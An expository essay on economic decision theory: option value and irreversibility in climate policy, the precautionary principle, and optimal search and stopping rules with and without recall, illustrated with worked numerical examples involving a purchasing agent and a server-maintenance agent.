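Pindyck also assumes that society will certainly be able to adopt the policy in ten years. In the main case, waiting is worth about $0.587 billion more than never adopting the policy, and acting now is worth $0.5 billion more. If the policy has only a probability *q* of still being politically possible, waiting is worth 0.587*q* billion dollars. Society should then act now if *q* is below about 0.85, so a risk of losing the chance greater than about 15% reverses the answer.

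### When learning argues for less action now

Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests that a society expecting better climate science should emit less in the meantime, to keep its options open. Charles Kolstad, an environmental economist, showed that the answer also depends on whether money spent on cutting emissions can be recovered. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes a three-period model of Kolstad's in which pollution never decays. Society can cut emissions in the first or second period, and between the two it learns more about the damage pollution does. Faster learning lowers first-period emissions if none of the abatement spending is sunk, but can raise or lower them if some of it is.

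*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) develops the same tension in theory and applies it to climate policy. If a society will soon know more about the damage from emissions, that can be a reason to emit less now, in case the damage is bad. It can also be a reason to build less pollution-control equipment now, if the equipment can't be scrapped when the damage turns out to be small.

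Alistair and David Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* found a similar result without any sunk equipment. In their model, as in Kolstad's 1996 model, emissions are irreversible in that a later government can stop emitting but cannot take gas back out of the air. They adapted an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects to learn about the damage than if it doesn't.

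This makes sense because the limit at zero matters only if the news is so bad that a later government would want negative emissions. In all milder cases, society can make up for an extra ton today by emitting less later. By then it will have learned how much to cut, which can reduce the need for a sacrifice now.

This reasoning weakens if the climate can pass a tipping point, because later cuts could not then make up for earlier emissions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. It cites research suggesting that, with realistic numbers, the irreversibility of emissions usually matters more. So the Ulphs' result is not a good general argument for delay. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty,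 learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for higher or lower emissions today.

### Epstein's condition

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general way to tell which way the prospect of learning pushes a decision. Let *x* be the size of today's action, such as the amount of land developed, and let π be the decision maker's beliefs when the next decision comes. *J*(*x*, π) is the best the decision maker can then expect to do. As Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state the result:

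- if the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is concave in π, better information makes the best *x* lower or leaves it unchanged;
- if the slope is convex in π, better information makes the best *x* higher or leaves it unchanged.

The slope is how much a little more action today adds to or takes from future prospects. A function is concave if spreading out its inputs without changing their average never raises its average value. Better information spreads out beliefs in this way, because the decision maker will end up more confident in one direction or the other. The condition therefore requires that a little more action today look worse, on average, when later beliefs will be more extreme.

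Suppose an acre of wild land will be worth 50 if developed and either 100 or 0, with equal probability, if left wild. A planner who won't learn which expects 50 either way, so developing the acre today doesn't change its expected value. A planner who will find out later loses 50 by developing today if the wild acre turns out to be worth 100, and loses nothing if it turns out to be worthless, because they could have developed it later anyway. The average loss is 25, so the prospect of learning is a reason to leave the land alone.

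Now suppose the planner can never develop the acre after today. Developing it still loses 50 if the wild land is valuable, but gains 50 if it is worthless, since the planner would otherwise have to keep it wild. The average change is 0, the same as without learning. When both choices are final, the slope is linear in the planner's beliefs, and later news doesn't affect the decision.

In Epstein's own example, the prospect of learning leads a saver to keep fewer options open. The saver spreads a fixed sum over three periods and, before the second, will learn what return savings will earn in the third. Saving more today keeps more choices open, but a saver who strongly prefers to spend about the same in every period will save *less* than if no information were coming. The information will help the saver divide the money better later on, which makes the later periods look more comfortable, so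 the saver evens things up by spending more now.

Narain and colleagues consider this case rather special, and in their simulations it arises from the wish for even spending, not from dislike of risk. They expect learning to favour flexibility as usual when a decision maker simply adds up benefits over time, as a company roughly does with profits. They also note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still favour the flexible choice where the condition fails. This matters for climate policy because Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of warming meets neither half of the condition.

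### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle appears in several international agreements. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not put off cost-effective prevention just because the science is uncertain. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask whether ordinary economics can justify this. They compare two societies that face the same risk and hold the same beliefs today, but only one of them expects science to improve. They take the principle to have an economic basis if the society that expects to learn takes at least as much care now as the other does.

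In the model, people consume a product over two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much has built up. Better information has two opposing effects on how much people should consume in the first period.

- People will use the product more sensibly later, so they can expect to be better off. This makes them less worried about the future and more willing to consume now.
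- Their later consumption will depend more on what the science shows, so their future is less predictable. This makes them want a reserve, and they get one by consuming less now.

The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, *A*, which measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. The strength of the second depends on absolute prudence, *P*, which measures how strongly people save against a future risk. Precaution wins when

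*P* > 2*A*.

For a common family of preferences, the value of an extra unit at consumption level *c* is *c*<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ is called relative risk aversion. Then *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. The principle therefore holds only if doubling consumption reduces that value by less than half.

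Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with a product that has two possible levels of toxicity, equally likely at first. With γ = 0.5, the best consumption today falls from 10 units to 4 if people expect research to move those odds to 70–30 one way or the other. It falls below 2 if nobody can remove the toxic stock later, because irreversibility is a further reason for caution. With γ = 2, the condition fails. Better information then raises consumption today if people can remove the stock, and can raise or lower it if they can't.

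Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is far from clear which case is realistic. The condition also works only for certain kinds of preferences or risks, such as a risk with just two possible levels of harm. And the result concerns only whether *expecting to learn* is a reason for extra care. A society with γ = 2 may still have strong reasons to restrict a toxic product, starting with the harm it expects.

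Some arguments for early action don't involve learning. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across many models by their regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for each model. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret leads to faster emissions cuts. This kind of caution guards against bad outcomes and doubtful models, so it doesn't depend on whether the decision can wait.

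Another version of the principle tells people to choose the act less likely to end in catastrophe, and to treat acts as equally acceptable when the chances are equal. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that this conflicts with the very weak requirement that, other things being equal, we should prefer the act that makes a bad result less likely. Suppose two plans each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to succeed otherwise. The principle allows either plan, even though the better one is preferable under the weak requirement. A defender could drop the clause about equal chances, but would still need a way to compare catastrophe with other serious losses. One of Stewart's examples is slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in the lives of millions.

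### If every act is irreversible

Sunstein points out that time runs in one direction, which suggests an objection to this way of thinking. If no moment returns, then every step is irreversible, and an agent that takes special care over irreversible steps must take special care over everything.

The agent should consider how far it can undo the effects of its choice and how close a substitute will remain, because the passing of the moment rarely matters in itself. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, makes the first consideration precise by defining the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as 1 divided by the direct cost of getting back to A. For example, making a white cloth white again after dyeing it black takes much more work than dyeing it did. If there is no way back, the cost is infinite and the reversibility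 is zero.

The essay mostly discusses choices where the status quo is easy to leave and hard to return to. It explains that if the current state were hard to leave, the question of leaving would seldom come up. A vanishing offer doesn't fit this pattern, because the agent can't preserve the status quo by declining. The definition still applies if we ask how hard it would be to get the declined option back. The essay also accepts that option value may matter little when the best opportunities are fleeting.

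Substitutes also vary in how closely they match what was lost. The OECD notes that a secondary forest can grow where farmers cleared a primary one and may look just like it, though its ecology will differ. The new forest may be close enough for someone who wants timber or shade, but not for a species that lived only in the old one.

A good substitute can make a now-or-never offer much less urgent. Suppose the software vendor's offer closes tonight, but a reseller will have the same service next week for 5 more. If the agent waits for the report, it can still buy the service when the contract is good, for a gain of 95 instead of 100. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 95 = 57, compared with 20 for signing today. The agent should let the offer go, even though *q* = 0 for that offer. It should sign tonight only if the reseller would charge at least 67 more.

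### A rescue and a security fix

A swimmer is in trouble off a beach, and the lifeguard has about a minute to decide whether to go in. Suppose the swimmer has a 50% chance of drowning if nobody goes and a 10% chance if the lifeguard does, and the lifeguard has a 2% chance of drowning in the attempt. Watching for longer would show how serious the danger is, but by then it would be too late to help. Waiting therefore has no value, and the chance to learn more is no reason for the lifeguard to hold back.

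Giving extra weight to bad outcomes doesn't settle which choice is cautious, because people may die either way. At worst, two people die if the lifeguard goes in and one dies if the lifeguard stays out, so a rule based only on the worst case would keep the lifeguard on the beach. It seems misleading to call that cautious, because going in cuts the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.12 and also lowers the chance that anyone dies.

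The answer changes for a bystander who swims badly. If a rescue attempt would lower the swimmer's chance of drowning only to 40% and give the bystander a 30% chance of drowning, it would raise the expected deaths to 0.7, so staying out and calling for help is the cautious choice, even though there will be no second chance to attempt the rescue. In some cases between these two, the expected deaths are about equal whether or not the bystander goes in. Comparing the losses then doesn't settle whether the bystander may volunteer for the risk, or whether anyone else may demand it.

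In the second case, an AI agent maintains a company's server, which has a security flaw that attackers have started to use. The agent can install a fix only during tonight's maintenance window, and the next window is a month away. Suppose that if the agent waits, there is a 10% chance that attackers will steal customer records before then, a loss of 1,000, and that if it installs the fix, there is a 20% chance that the fix will break the system, a loss of 50.

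Installing the fix is the cautious choice here on almost any reading. The expected loss is 10 with the fix and 100 without it. Engineers can also restore the old version by morning, but nobody can take back data that thieves have copied. The same fix will be available next month, but waiting would leave the server unprotected until then. Leaving a working system alone can look careful, and an agent would do so under any rule that treated inaction as harmless.

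The choice is harder if the server runs equipment in a hospital. Suppose the fix has a 2% chance of causing a failure that harms patients, a loss of 5,000 that restoring the old version would not undo. The expected loss is now 100 either way, but installing the fix risks a rarer and larger loss, so an agent that especially dislikes large losses would leave the system alone. An agent that distrusts the probabilities might install the fix. If the chance of theft could be as high as 30% and the chance of a failure no higher than 3%, the worst-case expected loss is 300 without the fix and 150 with it.

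Each of these agents could fairly be called cautious, so the size and spread of the losses don't determine which choice is cautious until someone decides how the agent should treat large losses and doubtful probabilities. But if the agent has a few hours before the window closes, it may be able to avoid the dilemma by testing the fix on a copy of the system. If a clean test lowered the estimated chance of a failure to 0.5%, the expected loss from installing the fix would fall to 25.

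## Passing over offers that cannot be recalled

In the examples so far, the purchasing agent considered one contract, and signing it left the agent free to sign others. Often an agent can accept only one offer. A company needs one payroll system and a tenant needs one flat, so accepting an offer ends the search. The agent has to compare each offer with what it could expect to find if it kept looking, and it may be right to turn down a now-or-never offer that is well worth having.

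The reason for waiting also differs. The agent delayed signing the contract to learn more about it. In most of the models below, the searcher already knows what the current offer is worth and waits for the chance of a different one.

### The reservation value

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, studied an unemployed worker who pays a fixed cost *c* for each job offer. The offers are independent draws from a distribution that the worker knows. After each offer, the worker either accepts it or pays for another, with no limit on the number of draws.

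Let *r* be what the worker can expect, after costs, from searching on in the best possible way. The future looks the same after every draw, so *r* never changes. The worker should accept an offer if it is worth at least *r*, which makes *r* the reservation value, the lowest offer a searcher should accept. Searching on means paying *c*, seeing a new offer *X*, and ending up with the better of *X* and *r*. So

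*r* = E[max(*X*, *r*)] − *c*,

where E stands for the average over all possible offers. Subtracting *r* from both sides and rearranging gives

*c* = E[max(*X* − *r*, 0)].

The left side is the cost of one more draw. The right side is the average improvement over *r* from that draw, counting offers below *r* as no improvement. At the reservation value, the average improvement equals the cost.

Suppose the purchasing agent needs one data service and approaches vendors in turn. Each offer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (1 might stand for $100,000), and each draw costs 0.02. A new offer beats the reservation value *r* with probability 1 − *r*, and by (1 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. At the reservation value, the expected gain from another draw equals its cost, so (1 − *r*)²/2 = 0.02 and *r* = 0.80. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five draws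 and costs 0.10 on average. The offer the agent accepts averages 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after costs.

Border (2000), in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, derives a version in which the worker is paid over time. A worker without a job receives unemployment pay *u* each period, and a worker who accepts a wage *w* earns it forever. Income one period later counts for only a fraction β as much, so a permanent wage is worth *w*/(1 − β) today. At the reservation wage *w*\*, accepting and searching on are equally good. A worker who searches on gets *u* now, and next period has either a better wage or a position worth as much as earning *w*\* forever. Therefore

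*w*\*/(1 − β) = *u* + β[*w*\* + *h*(*w*\*)]/(1 − β),

where *h*(*w*\*) is the average improvement on *w*\* from one more draw. This simplifies to

*w*\* − *u* = [β/(1 − β)] × *h*(*w*\*).

The left side is the income the worker gives up this period by turning down *w*\*. On the right, β/(1 − β) is the value today of an extra dollar in every period, starting with the next one. Multiplying it by *h*(*w*\*) gives the value of the pay rise the worker can expect from one more draw.

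Higher unemployment pay, more patience and better offers all raise the reservation wage. Wider variation between offers also raises it, even if the average offer stays the same, because the worker can turn down the bad ones. If the data-service offers ran only from 0.25 to 0.75, their average would still be 0.5, but the reservation value would be 0.61 instead of 0.80. Border also considers a worker who, after taking a job, has a probability α of being fired each period. In that case β becomes β(1 − α) in the last equation, which lowers the reservation wage because there is less reason to hold out for a very good job if it may not last.

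### When recall makes no difference

In these calculations, the searcher cannot return to an offer it has declined. Allowing recall would not change the best rule if the searcher knows the distribution of offers, the distribution never changes and the search can go on forever.

In Border's proof, a searcher with recall has a best offer so far and finds it worth paying for another draw. If the new offer is no better, the searcher has the same best offer, cost and future as before, so another draw must again be worth paying for. The searcher therefore never wants to go back to an offer it has declined, and accepts an offer only on first seeing it. A searcher without recall can follow the same plan and do equally well.

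Border then checks that the no-recall rule solves the problem with recall. With a fixed cost per draw, let *m* be the best offer so far, and suppose that holding it is worth the larger of *m* and *r*.

- If *m* is below *r*, drawing again is worth E[max(*X*, *r*)] − *c*. This equals *r*, which is more than *m*, so the searcher should continue.
- If *m* is above *r*, another draw improves on *m* by less than *c* on average, so the searcher should stop.

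For example, an agent with recall that has seen an offer of 0.70 should draw again, because a new draw improves on 0.70 by 0.045 on average and costs 0.02. If the next offer is 0.40, the agent can still take the 0.70, and another draw is still worth 0.045. An agent without recall has lost the 0.70 by then, but this does not matter because the rest of the search is worth 0.80. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, makes the same argument for someone selling a house.

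This limits the earlier conclusion that an agent facing a now-or-never choice should take any offer with a positive NPV. An offer of 0.70 that closes tonight is better than nothing but worse than continuing to search. If plenty of similar vendors are left, the agent should not lower its standard just because their offers expire. People seem to find this hard to see at first. *Recall Searching with and without Recall* (Di Cagno, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2014) found that recall made inexperienced searchers do worse.

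### When the search has to end

Most real searches have a deadline. The company may need its data service by the end of the quarter, which leaves time for only a few more vendors. In Ikuta's analysis of such searches, the reservation value with recall is the same however many draws remain. Without recall, it is lower but rises towards that value as the number of remaining draws grows.

To find the reservation value without recall, start from the last draw and work backwards. An agent with one draw left that declines its current offer will have to take whatever comes next, which is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 on average. It should therefore accept anything above 0.48. With two draws left, the agent knows that it will apply this rule to the next offer. Declining is then worth E[max(*X*, 0.48)] − 0.02, or 0.595. In general, if *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is the reservation value with *n* draws left,

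*r*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (1 + *r*<sub>*n*</sub>²)/2 − 0.02.

With recall, an agent whose best offer so far is *m* compares the 0.02 cost of another draw with the average improvement from that draw, which is (1 − *m*)²/2. The two are equal at *m* = 0.80. Above 0.80, neither the next draw nor any later one is worth its cost, because the best offer can only go up. So the agent never needs to look more than one draw ahead, and the number of draws left does not matter. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the general result for problems with this property.

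| Draws left | Reservation value with recall | Reservation value without recall | What recall adds to a new search of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.595 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.657 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.798 | 0.002 |

An agent with an offer of 0.60 and one draw left should decline it if the offer will stay open and accept it if it won't. With recall, the agent risks only the 0.02 cost of the draw. Without recall, it would give up 0.60 for a draw worth 0.48 on average. So near the end of a search, an agent should be less choosy if the options it declines disappear. With 20 draws left, it should be almost equally choosy in both cases.

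The last column shows how much better an agent with recall can expect to do when it starts with nothing in hand. The gain is largest for a search of three draws, where it is only 0.04, or $4,000 if the best possible offer is worth $100,000. Recall greatly changes which offers the agent should accept near the end, but it has a fairly small effect on how well the whole search turns out, because an agent without recall makes up for most of the loss by settling earlier.

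Every offer in this example is worth something. If some offers would lose the company money, the agent should turn those down even at the last draw, just as it would turn down a single bad contract.

### Candidates known only by rank

McCall's worker knows the distribution of offers. At the other extreme, the searcher in the secretary problem knows nothing about the distribution and can only rank the options seen so far. Ferguson's *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (1989) recounts that the problem appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960. *A Secretary Problem with a Sliding Window for Recalling Applicants* (2015) credits the first proofs of the solution to Lindley in 1961 and Dynkin in 1963.

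An employer interviews *n* applicants for one job in random order. After each interview, the employer can rank that applicant against the earlier ones, and must then either hire the applicant or reject them permanently. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all *n*.

The best rule is to reject the first *p* applicants, whatever they are like, and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Secretary problem* gives the chance of success as

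(*p*/*n*) × (1/*p* + 1/(*p* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1)).

To see why, suppose the best applicant comes just after the first *k*, where *k* is at least *p*. This has probability 1/*n*. The employer will still be looking at that point only if the best of the first *k* was among the *p* who had no chance of being hired, which has probability *p*/*k*. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over *k* gives the formula.

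With 10 applicants, the employer should reject the first three and will succeed about 40% of the time. With many applicants, the best share to reject is 1/*e* (where *e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37%, and the chance of success is also about 37%. The exact share is not critical. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* shows that an employer who rejects the first half succeeds at least a quarter of the time, and with many applicants the chance is about 35%.

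Losing recall shortens the employer's search, as it does for the agent with a deadline. If rejected applicants stayed available and interviewing cost nothing, the employer would interview all *n* and hire the best with certainty. Under the 1/*e* rule, the employer interviews about 74% of the applicants on average before stopping. The employer rejects the early applicants to learn what a good applicant looks like, so the rule is not advice to be choosier when options disappear.

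Learning this way also means that, about 37% of the time, the employer rejects the best applicant at the start and then finds nobody good enough to hire. An employer who could see each applicant's value and knew the distribution of values would not need this trial period, and could hire the best applicant about 58% of the time.

*The Memoryless Best-Choice Problem* (2026) keeps the goal of choosing the best offer and assumes a known distribution, but its buyer can neither remember past offers nor go back and accept them. Offers arrive rapidly, and all the buyer knows about the earlier ones is that none met the standard used at the time.

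The 1/*e* rule is a poor guide for most purchases, because it treats the second-best option as worthless. The agent looking for a data service would be happy with an offer of 0.95 even if a later vendor would have offered 0.97. It usually also knows something about prices before it starts, so it has less to learn from the first few vendors.

### Learning what to expect during the search

A searcher between these extremes has some idea of the distribution and revises it as offers arrive. McCall found that the best policy in this case has essentially the same form, with a critical value that the worker updates after each offer. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* investigates when the standard results for a known distribution carry over to a seller who is still learning the distribution.

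The equivalence between recall and no recall does not hold in general when the searcher is still learning how common good offers are. Border's proof relied on the searcher being in the same position after a disappointing draw as before it. For a searcher who is learning, a disappointing draw is evidence that good offers are rare, so an offer that was worth declining earlier may now be worth going back to.

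*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives the example of a job seeker with a fallback worth 2, which could be a current job or the best offer so far. A rejection reveals only that the new job would have been worth no more than the fallback. At first, the job seeker would stop only for something worth at least 3, and so keeps searching. Each rejection raises the odds that prospects are poor, from 1 to 19 at the start to 4 to 19 after one rejection and 16 to 19 after two. The job seeker gives up once the odds reach 2 to 7, so after the second rejection they settle for the fallback that was not good enough at the start.

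A simpler case shows how much the choice to keep searching depends on whether the agent can return to an earlier offer. The purchasing agent has an offer worth 0.60, and each further draw reduces its payoff by 0.05. The agent thinks the market is equally likely to be good or poor. In a good market, half the remaining vendors would make an offer worth 1 and the rest would offer nothing useful. In a poor market, no remaining vendor would make a useful offer.

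With recall, the agent should try another vendor. It has a 25% chance of finding an offer worth 1, an improvement of 0.40, so the draw is worth 0.10 and costs 0.05. If it fails, the chance that the market is good falls to 1/3, and the next draw is worth about 0.067. If that also fails, the chance falls to 1/5 and a third draw would be worth only 0.04, less than it costs, so the agent should go back to the first offer. This plan is worth about 0.66 on average.

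Without recall, an agent that declines the 0.60 can expect only about 0.32, even if it searches optimally from then on, so it should accept. Even though this search has no deadline, the agent becomes less choosy when the offer would disappear, because it does not know what other offers are out there.

An agent that never revises its beliefs can do much worse. McCall notes that a worker who overestimates the wages on offer will search for too long, and one who underestimates them will stop too soon. At least in the first data-service example, where offers run from 0 to 1, overestimating does far more harm. An agent that believed offers ran up to 1.2 would hold out for 0.98, need more than 50 draws on average, and spend more on searching than the service is worth. An agent that believed offers stopped at 0.9 would accept anything above 0.71 and still come out with about 0.79, very close to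 the best possible 0.80.

### When recall is uncertain

An offer that the agent declines may survive for a while. Ikuta names two early studies of this possibility, one by Landsberger and Peled and the other by Karni and Schwartz (1977), in *Search theory*. Its effect is easy to work out for the data service when one draw is left. If the agent declines an offer worth *r* that has survival probability *q*, the new draw is worth 0.48 on average, and having the old offer as a fallback adds *qr*²/2. The reservation value therefore solves

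*r* = 0.48 + *qr*²/2.

This gives 0.80 when *q* = 1 and 0.48 when *q* = 0, as before. At *q* = 0.9 the reservation value is 0.70, and at *q* = 0.5 it is 0.56. Even a 10% risk of losing the offer lowers the reservation value almost a third of the way from 0.80 to 0.48. An agent near a deadline should therefore not treat a vendor's offer as safe just because it will probably still be open.

If several offers are open and will last for different lengths of time, a single reservation value may not describe the best rule. In Ikuta's numerical example, the searcher has one period to go and another draw costs 0.01. An offer worth 0.61 from the previous period is still open but will certainly lapse after this one, while a new offer has a 98% chance of lasting until the end. What the searcher should do depends on the new offer:

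- If it is worth 0.23, stop and take the 0.61.
- If it is worth 0.65, continue.
- If it is worth 0.82, stop and take it.

A better new offer can be a reason to keep searching. An offer of 0.65 is a good fallback that will almost certainly still be there next period, so the searcher can let the 0.61 lapse and try for something better. If the new offer is 0.23, continuing would mean giving up the 0.61 with little to fall back on. In this example the searcher should continue if the new offer is between about 0.51 and 0.78, and stop otherwise. Ikuta proves that this pattern fades as the search gets longer, and that in the limit the searcher can ignore old offers, as if there were no recall.

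### When going back has a price

Sometimes a searcher can return to an old offer but gets less for it. For example, a home seller who goes back to an earlier buyer may be offered a lower price. In *Lookback Prophet Inequalities*, Benomar, Baudry and Perchet (2024) measure the value of this kind of recall by comparing the searcher with a "prophet" who knows every offer in advance and takes the best one.

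Without recall, a searcher who knows the distributions can always get at least half of what the prophet gets on average, and no rule can guarantee more. *Competition and Recall in Selection Problems* (2021) traces this result to 1970s work by Krengel and Sucheston, and Garling. To see why half is the limit, suppose a home seller has an offer of 1 and expects one more buyer, who has a 1% chance of offering 100 and will otherwise offer nothing. The seller gets 1 on average whether they accept the first offer or wait. The prophet waits only when the 100 is coming, and gets 1.99 on average.

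If the searcher can always recover at least a fraction γ of an offer it declined, the best possible guarantee rises to 1/(2 − γ), which is 2/3 when it can recover half and 1 when it can recover everything. But Benomar and colleagues also prove that the guarantee stays at one half if the recoverable fraction shrinks towards zero over time, or if the searcher has to pay a fixed fee to go back. A long run of worthless offers may follow a good one, so that almost nothing is left of it by the time the searcher returns, and a fixed fee may be larger than the offers themselves.

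These guarantees are for the worst possible sequence of offers. An agent that will see only a few more vendors can still gain from recall that fades, as in the example with one draw left.

Being able to cancel an accepted offer can take the place of recall. In *Prophet Inequalities with Cancellation Costs* (2024), the searcher can cancel an accepted offer by paying a penalty of *f* times its value. The guarantee is 3/5 when *f* = 2 and 2/3 when *f* = 1, compared with 1/2 when cancelling is impossible. If the penalty equaled the first offer, the home seller could accept the 1, cancel if the 100 arrived, and get 1.98 on average, almost as much as the prophet.

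Pursuing one offer can also make the searcher miss others. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes a student looking for a flat. The student cannot go back to a flat after passing it over. When the student applies for one, the landlord may refuse, and the student cannot apply for others while waiting for an answer. If the average wait is as long as it takes for *d* more flats to come up, the student can guarantee only 1/(*d* + 2) of what the prophet would get, which is a quarter when *d* = 2.

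The risk of refusal does not lower the guarantee if landlords answer immediately, because a student who is turned down can keep looking as before. Suppose continuing to look is worth 0.6 and each application has an even chance of success. With immediate answers, the student should apply for any flat worth more than 0.6. Now suppose landlords take a few days to reply, and by then continuing to look will be worth only 0.4. Applying for a flat worth *x* is then worth 0.5*x* + 0.2, which exceeds 0.6 only if *x* is above 0.8. The student should therefore be choosier about where to apply when answers are slow, even though they lose every flat they pass over.

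## Why a more risk-averse agent may accept sooner

The searchers in the last section went by expected value, so they valued a sure 0.48 and a gamble worth 0.48 on average equally. An agent that dislikes risk would take the sure 0.48. In a search without recall, such an agent usually accepts sooner, not later as one might expect, because it knows what the current offer is worth and can only guess at the next one.

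A search can become "riskier" in three ways: the offers may become more spread out, the agent may come to dislike risk more, or the agent may become less sure how the offers are distributed. These changes don't all have the same effect on how soon the agent accepts an offer.

A wider spread of offers raises the reservation value, as it did for the data service, because the agent can turn down the low ones. This effect depends on having further draws. With one draw left, the reservation value is 0.48 whether offers run from 0 to 1 or only from 0.25 to 0.75, because the agent has to accept whatever offer it draws.

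### A sure offer against a gamble

The usual way to model dislike of risk is to make each extra dollar worth less as income rises. This also makes a worker want steady income over time, which affects the search in its own way. QuantEcon's *Job Search V*, an online economics lecture, avoids the problem by changing only how the worker values an uncertain payoff *Y*. The average of *Y* gives way to

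−(1/*a*) × ln E[exp(−*aY*)],

where a larger *a* means more aversion to risk. If *Y* has a normal distribution, this is simply the mean minus *a*/2 times the variance. In the lecture's simulations, more risk-averse workers have lower reservation wages and spend less time unemployed.

The same formula works for the data service, where each draw costs 0.02. The first column below shows the agent's risk aversion as the sure amount it would accept in place of an even chance of 0 or 1. Amounts of 0.28 and 0.07 correspond to *a* = 2 and *a* = 10. The other columns give the reservation value with one draw left.

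| Sure amount worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 1 | Reservation value if the current offer stays open | Reservation value if it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no risk aversion) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Risk aversion has little effect if the current offer stays open, because the agent then risks only the 0.02 cost of another draw. If the offer lapses, an agent that declines it gives up something certain for something that might be worthless, and the reservation value falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom. So a risk-averse agent has more reason than others to settle early when the options it declines disappear. With many draws left, the difference between the columns shrinks, as it did for an agent that went by averages.

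Near the end of a search, a wider spread of offers lowers a risk-averse agent's reservation value instead of raising it. On the last draw, the agent in the bottom row has a reservation value of 0.39 if offers run from 0.25 to 0.75, but 0.21 if they run from 0 to 1.

### Judging by the worst plausible distribution

So far the agent has known the distribution of offers. If it doesn't, one rule is to judge each choice by the plausible distribution that makes it look worst, then take the choice that comes out best. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, and the standard version is due to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, applied this kind of caution to job search and found that although more risk in the wage offers raises the reservation wage, more ambiguity about their distribution lowers it.

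In a simpler version of the data-service search, each vendor has either a service worth 1 or nothing useful, and approaching a vendor costs 0.1. If a share *p* of vendors has the service, the agent needs 1/*p* approaches on average, so searching is worth 1 − 0.1/*p*. With *p* = 1/2 that is 0.80, so the agent should turn down an offer of 0.70 that closes tonight.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the chance is either 1/4 or 3/4. Either figure might apply to any vendor, so the agent learns nothing about the next vendor from meeting one. An agent that gave the two figures equal weight would still use 1/2 and decline the 0.70. An agent that assumes the worst case uses 1/4, values searching at only 0.60, and accepts. If the two figures were 1/8 and 7/8, this second agent would value searching at 0.20 and accept almost anything useful.

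The average chance is 1/2 throughout. Only the agent's confidence in it has changed, and the worst-case rule ignores the possibility that the market is better than expected. *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2015) tested the prediction on students. It quotes Nishimura and Ozaki's explanation that people who lose confidence in their forecasts generally prefer certainty, which accepting an offer provides.

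#### A little optimism can reverse the effect

This result depends on the agent being pessimistic about everything it doesn't know. Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, model an agent that gives weight α to the best case and the rest to the worst. They find that ambiguity shortens the search only if α is low enough.

In their simplest example, the agent's main estimate is that wages are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, but it doesn't fully trust that estimate. Take the range to be 0 to 1, with a reservation wage of *R*. An ordinary draw improves on *R* by (1 − *R*)²/2 on average. To the extent that the agent distrusts its estimate, it replaces the ordinary draw with a weight of α on the best possible wage, which improves on *R* by 1 − *R*, and a weight of 1 − α on the worst, which doesn't improve on it at all. The replacement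 is worth α(1 − *R*). This is more than the ordinary draw is worth, and so prolongs the search, whenever

α > (1 − *R*)/2.

Suppose there is no unemployment pay. If income one period later counts for 90% as much as income now, the reservation wage without ambiguity is 0.63, and ambiguity prolongs the search when α is above about 19%. If later income counts for 99% as much, the reservation wage is 0.87 and the threshold for α falls to about 7%. A patient worker already holds out for a wage near the top of the range, which few offers beat, so even a small weight on the best possible wage matters a great deal. Kishishita and colleagues show that for any positive α, a sufficiently patient worker searches longer when ambiguity increases.

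This makes it hard to predict the direction of the effect from knowing only that an agent is cautious. A patient agent that is 90% pessimistic could respond to doubt about the market by holding out longer.

### When acting is the uncertain step

The worker in these models knows exactly what the accepted job will pay, so accepting it ends the ambiguity. A company that builds a factory takes on ambiguity because it doesn't know what the factory will earn.

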